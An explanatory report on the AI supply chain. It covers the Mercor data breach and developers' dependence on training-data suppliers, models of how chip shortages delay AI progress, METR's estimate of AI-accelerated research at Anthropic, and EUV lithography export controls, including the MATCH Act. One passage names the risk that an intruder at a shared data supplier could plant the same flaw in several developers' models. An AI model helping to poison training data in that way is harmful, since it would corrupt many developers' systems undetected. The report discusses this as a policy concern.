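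Meta suspended its work with Mercor by early April and later ended the relationship, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. OpenAI continued its projects while it checked whether the breach had exposed its datasets, and said the breach did not affect user data (Benzinga). Anthropic also investigated. Mercor said in June that all the leading AI developers had increased their work with it in recent months. That can't include Meta, which had still not resumed work with Mercor in late July.

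Losing Meta did little visible harm to Mercor. In July it was in early talks to raise money at a $20 billion valuation, double its valuation the previous October.

### Replacing a supplier and keeping a secret

A data company can put people to work in hours, whereas a chipmaker can need 18 to 24 months to approve a new supplier of tungsten hexafluoride. After Katya's first project ended, Mercor offered her another within days, with a briefing 45 minutes after she signed the contract. The workers are freelancers who can sign up with several companies, so a developer that changes supplier can often draw on much the same pool of people. Switching still takes weeks because the new supplier has to learn the developer's standards, and unfinished projects may be lost.

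Lost secrecy works differently. A developer can't keep a reserve of it or buy more elsewhere, and changing supplier after a leak protects only future plans. Using several suppliers, the usual remedy for a fragile supply chain, can even make leaks more likely. If each of $k$ suppliers has an independent chance $p$ of a breach in a given year, the chance of at least one breach is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each supplier independently has a 5% chance of a leak, a developer with four suppliers has about a 19% chance of at least one leak, but about a one in 160,000 chance that all four leak. The developer can reduce the damage from any one leak by giving each supplier a small part of its work. But the suppliers may share software such as LiteLLM, and one attack on that software could expose them all.

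Developers can also protect themselves by making contractors work on the developer's platforms and by hiding their names from the workers. Katya's managers referred only to "the client". A developer can also do the work itself, but this can cause unrest among its staff. Meta assigned elite engineers to label data, and by June 2026 its 6,500-person Applied AI unit was in open revolt, according to *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026). Keeping data in-house doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Meta collected detailed records of its employees' work to train its models, then paused the project after the data became visible across the company (TechSpot, *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible*, 2026).

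### Whether models can make their own data

Models now write many of their own training examples. One model can produce questions and answers, and another can grade them. This works best where a computer can check the result, as it can with code. Elsewhere, people still have to decide what makes an answer good and catch the grading model's mistakes, so human experts write fewer answers and more standards for judging them.

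Some researchers expect simulated practice environments to replace human feedback for some kinds of work. For example, a model might complete a task in a copy of an office program while software checks whether the task was done. Developers may build these environments themselves, but they also buy them. Mercor acquired Deeptune, a company that designs them, in July 2026, so a developer that switches from human graders to practice environments may still be paying the same supplier.

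So far, model-generated data has not reduced spending on human experts. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year, and it expected to reach $2.8 billion by the end of 2026. It told investors that model developers would provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, mainly because it hoped to sell more to other companies. That forecast, from fundraising documents, is weak evidence about what developers will need. Developers' dependence on human experts is more likely to shrink first in programming and mathematics, where automatic checks are good, than in fields like law or medicine.

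### Few rules for a shared supplier

Farrell and Newman distinguish between the power to cut others off from a network (the chokepoint effect) and the power to observe them through it (the panopticon effect). A data company is much better placed for the second, because its customers can leave quickly but it can see what several rival developers are trying to teach their models. An investor, a hacker or a government with authority over the company could try to exploit that access.

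Mercor had to notify people whose personal information the intruder took, and that notice is public. It told each customer privately what the investigation had found. There seems to be no general duty to tell regulators or the public when a supplier loses AI developers' training plans, so outsiders still can't tell how serious the breach was. American merger rules generally require companies to report large purchases of voting shares in advance, but they exempt non-voting shares like those Meta bought.

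Cen and colleagues, whose map of the industry includes Scale and Mercor, argue that responsibility becomes fragmented when many organisations jointly produce an AI system. Developers can protect their commercial secrets through contracts, so protecting those secrets may not by itself justify new rules. The risk of tampering is a stronger reason, because an intruder who could alter a shared supplier's files might plant the same flaw in several companies' models, and each company might see only its own part of the problem. There is no report of such tampering at Mercor.

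Developers also share suppliers of other services, such as security testing. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one outside company was involved in incidents during security tests at all three developers. Regulators could require shared suppliers to report breaches confidentially and to keep each customer's work from any shareholder that competes with that customer. But these rules would burden small suppliers more than large ones, and might leave developers with fewer suppliers to choose from.

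A supplier's customers may also be in rival countries. Mercor plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and hopes to work for Chinese model developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. US chip export controls do not cover this trade, so a Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia's best processors might still hire the company that helps train OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

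## How long a chip shortage would delay AI progress

A chip shortage would probably delay AI developers more than the trouble at Scale AI or Mercor did, but how much depends on whether one measures chip deliveries, installed compute or AI progress. New chips add to the stock already running in data centres, and the pace of AI progress depends on that stock and on how well researchers use it. Even if factories ran out of helium and stopped making chips, developers could keep training models on the chips they already have.

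### Deliveries and the installed stock

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Call the stock at the start of a year 1. In a normal year factories add 2.3 and the stock ends at 3.3. If deliveries run 30% lower all year, factories add 1.61 and the stock reaches 2.61. The delay is the time that the stock would normally take to grow from 2.61 to 3.3:

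$$d = \frac{\ln(3.3/2.61)}{\ln 3.3} \approx 0.20 \text{ years}$$

That is about 2.4 months. The delay is short because the stock grows so fast.

If deliveries stop for the whole year, the stock stays at 1 and the industry ends the year 12 months behind. If factories then return to the output they would have reached anyway, they add 7.59 in the second year, which brings the stock to 8.59 instead of 10.89 and shrinks the delay to about 2.4 months. But if the industry also lost a year of expansion because nobody could build factories or install machines, the second year adds only 2.3 and the delay stays at 12 months.

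A shortage therefore causes a much longer delay if it slows the growth of chip deliveries than if it only lowers their level. Even a permanent 30% cut in deliveries would never put the stock of chips more than 3.6 months behind, provided that deliveries kept growing 3.3-fold a year from the lower level.

These figures assume that growth is smooth, that developers use chips as soon as they arrive and that no chips wear out. If a tenth of the installed chips failed during a year without deliveries, the delay would be 13 months. A shortage would take some weeks to reach data centres, because factories could still finish and sell chips already in production. A developer with chips it cannot yet power would notice the shortage even later.

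Growth in compute capacity may also have slowed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a 2.6-fold rise over a year, a figure published in November 2026. At that rate, a 30% cut in chip production would delay progress by 2.6 months. After a one-year stoppage, progress would still be 3.4 months behind a year after the factories recover, because a slower-growing industry takes longer to make up for lost chips.

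The effect of a chip shortage on AI progress depends on who gets the chips as well as on the world total. The leading AI developers used only a minority of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they could grow during a shortage by taking compute from others. Suppose a developer uses 10% of the world's compute and plans to quadruple it, as OpenAI roughly did in both 2024 and 2025. In a normal year, the world's stock would also grow, and the developer would end up with 12% of it. If deliveries stopped, the developer would need 40% of the existing stock. The richest developers could get some of the extra compute by outbidding other customers, but they couldn't all do so at once.

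### What a lost input costs at first and later

Whether deliveries fall by 30% or stop altogether depends on how quickly chipmakers can replace whatever they have lost. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, compare the damage before and after that replacement. Suppose the supply of an input falls by a fraction $\delta$. If $M$ is what buyers normally spend on the input and $V$ is the value of all the final goods that need it, then

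$$\text{long-run loss} \approx \delta M, \qquad \text{short-run loss} \le \delta V$$

A shortage stops production at some factories in the short run because they have no substitute for the missing input. In the long run, producers can make the input at a higher cost or use something else, so the economy loses only the extra cost.

Elliott and Jackson apply this to integrated circuits. About $500 billion worth of chips go into final goods worth about $5 trillion. A 5% fall in chipmakers' productivity costs about $25 billion in the long run, but a 5% shortage of chips can cost ten times as much, $250 billion, in the short run. The ratio between the two losses is $V/M$, the value of the final goods divided by the value of the input, so it is largest for inputs that make up the smallest share of the final goods' value. Helium accounts for less than 1% of a wafer's cost, so a shortage that stops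 wafer production could cost more than 100 times the value of the missing gas.

The economist Larry Summers, whom they quote, made the same point about electricity. Electricity is about 4% of the economy, so a calculation from its share of spending implies that losing 80% of it would reduce output by about 3%, which almost nobody would believe.

There is some evidence for large short-run losses. Elliott and Jackson cite a study estimating that the 2011 earthquake in Japan reduced national growth by 0.47 percentage points. The disaster area accounted for less than 0.1 points of this, and most of the effect came from shortages spreading to customers and suppliers elsewhere. Another study they cite found that firms could hardly replace lost inputs within a quarter. The earthquake study found a little more substitution within a year.

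The short-run formula gives an upper limit on losses. They are smaller if some factories use another supplier or a different technology, or if the remaining supply goes to the buyers who value it most. The last of these got chipmakers through the 2026 helium shortage. It would be much harder with T-glass, because one company makes most of it.

A carmaker needs new chips for every car it sells, but a company that runs a chatbot can keep it running on processors it has already installed. In a shortage, chip designers would lose sales at once, while AI developers would fall behind gradually, roughly as calculated above.

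### A model that ties progress to compute

A 12-month delay in compute would not necessarily delay AI progress by 12 months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the relationship. It measures progress by an AI agent's time horizon, the length of the software tasks the agent can complete half the time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

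In the model, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, $C$, multiplied by a factor $A$ for how much better algorithms have become. Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which use computing power $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how much more experiments help, and $\beta$ measures how much harder new ideas become to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Algorithms can improve at a steady rate only if growth in the number of experiments exactly offsets the growing difficulty, which happens when $A$ grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times the growth rate of $E$.

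The last step is from effective compute to time horizon. If a 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by $\varepsilon$ per cent, and computing power for training and experiments both grow at the rate $g$, the horizon grows at the rate

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

The paper estimates $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45 and takes an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ from earlier work on OpenAI. With those numbers, the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute. The forecast depends mainly on the form of the equation, because halving $g$ halves $g_Y$ whatever the constants are. If $g$ halved, a horizon that doubles every seven months would double every 14 months instead.

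Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\varepsilon$ is constant on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so differences between them come mostly from compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute over about four orders of magnitude. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families and benchmarks, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute.

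The fit is good, but it tests only the link from training compute to time horizon, not the model's assumption that algorithms improve in proportion to experiments. The line also flattens slightly for the largest models, and the team estimated most of the horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. The model is also supported by the steady growth of both compute and time horizon from 2019 to 2025. But research staff grew over those years too, so the trend alone can't show whether compute or staff drove the growth in time horizon.

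The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and AI that does so with 80% reliability arrives seven years later than the trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the flattening for large models is real, the delays are longer, with week-long tasks delayed by seven years instead of two.

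### A one-year shock in the same model

Those delays come from a lasting slowdown, but most supply shocks are temporary. When deliveries stop, installed chips keep running experiments, so algorithms still improve for a while. The table shows the delays in months when the model's equations are applied to the three cases above, with $\beta$ set to 1 for illustration and $\lambda$ to 0.95.

| Deliveries | Compute, end of year | Compute, a year later | Progress, end of year | Progress, a year later |
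|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% lower for a year, then normal | 2.4 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| None for a year, then normal | 12 | 2.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| None for a year, expansion also lost | 12 | 12 | 8.1 | 10.4 |

In a year without new chips, algorithms still improve 2.1-fold, compared with the usual 3.1-fold, so AI falls eight months behind rather than a full twelve. But progress recovers more slowly than compute because researchers can't go back and run the experiments they missed, so the delay keeps growing towards twelve months.

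A developer could temporarily hide some of the delay. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses 10% of research compute and experiments use the rest. With no new chips, a developer could make its training run 3.3 times larger by raising that share to 33%. This would cut its compute for experiments by a quarter, and it could not do the same the next year.

### When AI does the research

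Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, rather than researchers' time, limits how fast algorithms improve. This assumption rules out what they call a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster without more chips. They say the assumption is open to dispute.

Newer data suggest that the formula may already be failing. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. For the formula to hold with the same constants, compute growth would have had to rise from 3.3-fold to nearly 11-fold a year, but even OpenAI's compute grew only about fourfold. The shorter doubling time could partly reflect AI companies' focus on programming, which the tasks measure.

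Stronger evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data and held about 15 interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the current speed-up and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute.

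Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 if it includes other developers' models. METR also measured tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may be slower. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check the doubling and can hardly check the 80% at all.

Doubling the rate of overall progress requires a much larger gain in research, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If algorithms and training compute had each contributed half of earlier progress, and compute growth stayed the same, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and if labour and compute matter equally,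 tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for the growing difficulty of new ideas, Cotra estimates an uplift of around tenfold, close to the twelvefold that Anthropic staff report informally.

The dispute over the 80% is about a different use of compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR ruled out growth in training compute but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress is proportional to

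$$L^{0.55} E^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour. If both inputs rise by the same factor, AI earns 55% of the credit for that progress and compute earns 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves AI with 44% of the total speed-up and experiment compute with 36%. The split assumes that Anthropic can add chips without paying steeply more for each one, which is doubtful when memory is sold out. If it could not, AI deserves more of the credit. Anthropic's spending on compute has nevertheless been rising about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, so some of the speed-up very likely came from more experiments.

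### What a shortage would do in each case

Whitfill and colleagues include a version of their model with research labour, which makes it possible to compare the two views. With their estimates, progress is proportional to

$$1.31\,g_C + 0.64\,g_L$$

where $g_C$ and $g_L$ are the growth rates of compute and labour, in logarithms. Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year and labour 1.6-fold, the rate at which OpenAI's staff has grown. If compute then stops growing, only 16% of the usual progress remains in the long run. If AI instead multiplies effective labour tenfold in a year, roughly the total uplift that Cotra infers, nearly 80% remains even with no growth in compute.

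That 80% is probably too optimistic. Labour would have to grow tenfold every year to sustain it. AI researchers also run on chips, so a developer with a fixed stock could add them only by making its models more efficient or by serving fewer customers. The formula also lets labour replace compute without limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which extra labour helps less and less when compute is fixed. Software progress then reaches a ceiling of

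$$\alpha^{1/\rho}$$

times its present pace, however many AI researchers there are. Here $\alpha$ is the weight on compute, and $\rho$ is negative when the two inputs replace each other poorly. At $\rho = -0.2$, Forethought puts the ceiling at about 30, which a one-year shortage would be unlikely to reach. With equal weights and $\rho = -1$, the ceiling is only 2. Nobody has measured $\rho$ well for AI research, and so a long shortage could leave most of the progress intact or very little of it.

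METR found no bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from speeding up its AI development further over the next year (Chan and Huamani 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). This is weak evidence about the effects of a chip shortage, because the company has been buying chips at an extraordinary rate. The detailed analysis of bottlenecks would help, but Anthropic redacted it, according to Mowshowitz (2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

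These views differ little on a shock like a 30% cut in chip deliveries for a year, since even the model in which AI progress depends most on compute gives a delay of under two months. They differ most on a stoppage that lasts several years or ends the industry's expansion, such as a war over Taiwan might cause. Such a stoppage would probably also widen the gap between AI developers. Those whose AI models already do much of their research could keep improving them with the chips they have, while a newcomer would lack both the chips and the AI models whose research could make up for the shortage.

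## Lithography machines as a point of control

Governments can also cause a chip shortage on purpose. Since 2019 the United States and the Netherlands have kept China from buying extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and which only ASML makes. No Chinese chipmaker has ever received one. But China bought hundreds of ASML's older machines, made advanced chips with them and began to build its own machines. By late 2026 the main dispute was over whether ASML should keep repairing the machines China already has.

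### How an EUV machine makes its light

A lithography machine projects the pattern of one chip layer from a template, called a mask, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is about

$$w = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength of the light and $NA$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather. The factor $k$ depends on the chipmaker's process and rarely falls much below 0.3. Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The best of them, called immersion machines, use a wavelength of 193 nm and keep a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises $NA$ to 1.35. With $k$ at 0.3, they print lines about 43 nm wide. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, so a machine with an $NA$ of only 0.33 can print lines of about 12 nm.

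To make extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the machine fires about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. One laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a stronger one turns it into a plasma at roughly 220,000°C, which gives off the light. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it on to the mask and the wafer.

Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine needs a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has dozens of alternating layers of silicon and molybdenum, each a few nanometres thick, and the weak reflections from all the layers add up. A mirror still loses about 30% of the light. After 11 reflections, including one off the mask, $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%, of the light reaches the wafer.

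### Why only ASML sells them

American national laboratories did much of the early research on EUV, with money from Intel and other chipmakers. ASML joined their programme in 1999. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought an EUV machine to market. ASML needed almost two decades and more than €6 billion to turn the research into machines that chipmakers could use in volume production, which began in 2019. Intel, Samsung and TSMC helped by buying shares in the company in 2012.

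A second seller would have to spend sums similar to ASML's to enter a small market. Only five or so companies buy EUV machines in quantity. ASML sold 48 of them in 2025 for about €11.6 billion, an average of roughly €240 million each. The newest type, which has a larger numerical aperture ($NA$), costs around €350 million.

In October 2026, ASML reported record quarterly sales of €11.7 billion and warned that it could not make lithography machines fast enough to meet AI demand, according to Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026). Gore-Langton's *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (2026) reports that it had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and perhaps another 30% in 2028. Together, these increases would raise capacity by 69%. Huxiu's *每天净赚4亿，阿斯麦仍有烦恼* (2026) reports that management still expects to fall short of demand in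 both years because ASML's own suppliers limit how fast it can expand. The shortage makes export controls cost ASML less, since other customers would probably take many of the machines it could not sell to China.

### The suppliers behind ASML

The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for ASML's EUV machines. They are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre high. Trumpf, also German, makes the laser that hits the tin. The laser has more than 450,000 parts, and ASML has no other supplier for it or for the mirrors. A fire at a key Zeiss building could therefore stop production of EUV machines worldwide, and there is no stock of finished machines to cover the gap.

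Cymer makes the light source for ASML's lithography machines in San Diego. ASML bought Cymer in 2013, but the factory remains under American law. This gives the US government two ways to control a Dutch product. It can stop the factory from supplying parts for machines bound for China, or it can claim authority over the whole machine because the machine contains American parts or technology.

American export law has traditionally applied to a foreign product sold to China only if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers products made with American technology even if they contain no American parts. The US government can make either rule stricter without the Dutch government's consent, but enforcing it against an ally is harder.

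### How the controls grew

SMIC, China's largest foundry, ordered an EUV machine in 2018. The Dutch government had issued an export licence but let it expire in mid-2019 after American officials lobbied against the sale. Reuters later reported that American officials had first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but the machine's American parts fell short of the 25% threshold, so their remaining option was to persuade the Dutch.

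Controls on DUV machines came later. In October 2022 the United States stopped its own toolmakers from supplying China's advanced chip factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. The Dutch government announced its own limits in March 2023, and from September that year ASML needed a licence to export its more precise immersion machines. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to slightly older models by cutting the 25% threshold for American content to zero for machines going to advanced Chinese factories. It in effect claimed jurisdiction over those models until September 2024, when the Dutch government brought them under its own licensing.

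American toolmakers may not service equipment in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of etching and deposition machines, can. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls this a major gap and adds that American companies resent their rivals earning money from this work. It puts that income at up to 25% of a company's total, which can't be right for ASML in 2026 because its whole Chinese business, including new machines, is only about 20% of sales.

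### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress introduced a bill in April 2026 to close that gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would give allies that make chip equipment 150 days to adopt American restrictions. If they did not, American agencies would have to impose controls on the allies' exports, including products with any amount of controlled American content. The agencies could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days.

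The House text covers every immersion machine, whatever its precision, as well as tools that make the vertical connections in high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Its definition of servicing includes remote troubleshooting, software updates and training. It exempts existing foreign-owned factories in China, which protects Samsung and SK Hynix. ChinaTalk expects the act to make controls almost impossible for a future president to undo, but the House text would expire after five years.

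The Dutch foreign ministry called such extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). ChinaTalk cites a bad precedent from 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the order within months. A similar revolt is less likely now because Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese over chip tools for years, and the allies have already accepted some American authority over the tools. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* raises more concern about the bill's breadth and its effect on European relations.

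The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 22 April. Over the summer Semafor reported that the White House opposed it. Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to this, removing the last committee obstacle. By then negotiators had softened the rule on repairs so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, instead of facing an outright ban (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

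The bill may still miss the deadline. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (8 December 2026) reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said it might slip to 2027. The sponsors would then have to reintroduce it, because a new Congress takes office in January.

### What China did with older machines

The gradual approach gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. Under existing licences, ASML could ship many of the newly restricted machines until the end of 2023. The table, based on ASML's annual reports and forecasts, shows its total sales to China, including servicing.

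| Year | ASML's total sales | Sales to China | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | €21.2 billion | €2.9 billion | 14% |
| 2023 | €27.6 billion | €7.3 billion | 26% |
| 2024 | €28.3 billion | €10.2 billion | 36% |
| 2025 | €32.7 billion | about €10 billion | nearly a third |
| 2026 (forecast) | €44–45 billion | about €9 billion | about 20% |

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in two years while the export rules were tightening. Stockpiling is probably not the whole explanation, because Chinese companies were also building factories for ordinary chips, and ASML had machines to spare when other customers cut orders in 2023. China's share of ASML's sales has fallen since then, but this exaggerates the decline, because in euros China will buy almost as much in 2026 as in 2024.

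The threat of the MATCH Act may have started another rush to stockpile machines. CFi.CN's *ASML 26Q3业绩爆表 光刻机供不应求扩产再提速* (2026) reports that ASML's revenue from mainland China rose 109.5% between the second and third quarters of 2026. One quarter is weak evidence, since a few large deliveries can move the figure. The bill would require officials to weigh the risk of more stockpiling when deciding whether to extend the deadline.

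SMIC used its DUV machines to make chips that other foundries were making with EUV. An immersion DUV machine can't print a 20 nm line in one exposure, but a factory can build up a fine pattern from several coarser ones. In 2023 TechInsights found a 7 nm SMIC processor in a Huawei phone, and in late 2025 it found a denser SMIC processor that still fell short of TSMC's 5 nm generation.

Printing a layer in several passes is slow and wasteful. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error, because each pattern must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. If each pass ruins 0.5% of chips and a chip has 10 layers with very fine patterns, 95% of chips survive with one pass per layer, but only 82% survive with four. The real losses are larger. In early 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 40% of the AI processors SMIC was making for Huawei worked, up from about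 20% a year before.

The control therefore failed to stop China from making advanced chips, but it made them scarcer and more expensive. It also capped how far SMIC can advance, because each new generation of chips needs more passes. China relies on just 343 DUV machines for advanced chips, according to Chiu (2026) in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*.

### China's own lithography

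Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had built a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The machine, finished in early 2025, fills almost a whole factory floor. The team included former ASML engineers, some of whom worked under false names, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The team used parts from older ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates took components apart to learn how to copy them.

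China's prototype EUV machine produces EUV light but had not made a working chip when Reuters reported on it. StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors* overstates its progress by describing it as able to make advanced chips. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. The main difficulty was precision optics. China can't buy Zeiss's mirrors, and hiring ASML's former engineers doesn't give it Zeiss's polishing skills.

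ASML took 18 years to get from a working prototype in 2001 to commercial chips. China should be faster, because it knows which approach works and has parts to copy. Even so, getting there by 2028 would mean doing the same work in three years. Even after a machine can make a few good chips, much work remains before it can run day and night in a factory.

Chinese immersion machines are closer to being ready. Chiu expected leading Chinese chipmakers to receive the first of them late in 2026, but judged them not ready for production. Huxiu reports that news of a breakthrough in July pushed down the shares of equipment makers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told reporters in October that Chinese lithography makers had made no significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026).

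### Refusing repairs

Refusing to sell China new lithography machines takes years to have much effect. Chipmakers order machines a year or more before they need them and then spend months installing them, and their existing machines can last for decades. The refusal limits the growth of Chinese chip output but does not reduce current output.

Refusing repairs would work faster. ChinaTalk explains that ASML and Tokyo Electron station engineers at their customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts, such as the lasers in DUV machines, which come from Cymer or Japan's Gigaphoton. Some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop within a year without this help. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the MATCH Act, more cautiously expects Huawei's machines to become obsolete within a few years.

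The gap between those forecasts may come down to how many parts a factory can salvage. Suppose each machine needs $m$ parts a year that China cannot make or buy, and stripping one machine yields $p$ usable parts for the others. The number still running after $t$ years is roughly

$$N(t) = N_0\,e^{-mt/p}$$

where $N_0$ is the number at the start. If each machine needs two such parts a year and a stripped machine yields only one, half the fleet is gone in four months. If it yields six, half is still running after two years. These inputs are illustrative, and the salvaged parts would themselves be worn. Spare parts bought in advance would delay the decline, and a Chinese substitute for half the missing parts would make it half as fast.

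China could probably find substitutes for some parts. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible supplier of light sources and describes an active trade in unauthorised parts. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and live there, so Chinese factories could hire them if ASML had to leave. ChinaTalk therefore doubts that the factories would stop abruptly. It is less optimistic about China's position in lithography than in etching and deposition, where Chinese machines are already good. It thinks Chinese advanced chipmaking might take some years to recover if ASML's machines did fail.

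Under the softened version of the MATCH Act, American officials could approve repairs one licence at a time, allowing a laser replacement one month and refusing it the next. This would give them finer control than the original ban and make it easier for a president to trade repairs for concessions from Beijing.

### Whether controls speed up the substitutes

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). This seems to conflict with Fouquet's view that Chinese rivals are no threat, but both could be right if Chinese chipmakers put little effort into local machines while they can still buy ASML's. Both claims also serve ASML's interest in keeping its Chinese customers and reassuring its investors.

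There is some evidence for Dassen's argument. The Chinese EUV project grew out of a six-year effort to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers, which began around the time the Dutch licence lapsed. But China had been trying to make lithography machines since long before that. Its best-known maker, SMEE, dates from 2002 and struggled for many years while ASML sold freely to its potential customers. Controls probably gave those customers a reason to accept worse local machines and help improve them.

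If export controls lead China to replace ASML's machines with its own sooner, this mostly hurts ASML's future sales and American leverage. It does not by itself give China better chips than it would have had if ASML had kept selling to it, because China would then have used ASML's machines. Faster substitution is a stronger argument against a control when that control undermines another. What China learns from building DUV machines could help it build EUV machines, which it can't buy anyway. If a ban on selling and repairing immersion DUV machines brought China's EUV machines forward from 2032 to 2030, the United States would lose two years of its stronger control, on EUV, in exchange for tightening the weaker one, on DUV.

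The EUV delay looks worthwhile for a government that wants a lead. If SMIC had received its machine in 2019 and taken five years to master it, it might have been making EUV chips by 2024. China's own targets imply 2028 to 2030 at the earliest, so the refusal has delayed China by at least four to six years. Over the same period, the leading American AI developers multiplied their compute many times. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank quoted by Manufacturing Dive, credits controls on chipmaking tools with preserving the American lead in computing power for AI. Those controls were one cause among several, since the United States also restricted finished chips.

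The arguments for and against refusing repairs are more evenly balanced. The threat is most useful before Chinese immersion machines are good enough for production, and Chiu argues that continued servicing is speeding their progress. Chiu also points out that Washington could already act under existing rules. Waiting would weaken the threat, but refusing repairs could help China justify more spending on local machines and would give it less reason to hold back its own controls.

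### What ASML needs from China

ASML itself depends on Chinese materials. The motors that move wafers inside its machines use strong magnets made with rare earths, a group of metals refined mostly in China. A machine contains only a small amount of these metals, but it can't place a wafer accurately without the magnets. When Beijing announced wider controls on rare earths in October 2025, ASML told investors that it had enough in stock for the short term.

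China also has leverage as a customer. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, nearly all of its expected Chinese business in 2026. Because its order book is full, ASML could replace lost machine sales more easily than lost magnets. A magnet cut-off would affect ASML only after its suppliers had used up their stocks, but it would then also delay EUV machines for TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

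## Rare earths, design software and Nexperia in 2025

The rare-earth rules that worried ASML in October 2025 were part of a year-long trade fight in which China held back rare earths and the United States held back chip-design software. Carmakers also ran short of parts when the Dutch and Chinese governments fought over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Some of the controls from that period were traded away after the other side responded in kind, but others are still in force. This only partly supports the conclusion many people drew, that retaliation soon cancels out such leverage.

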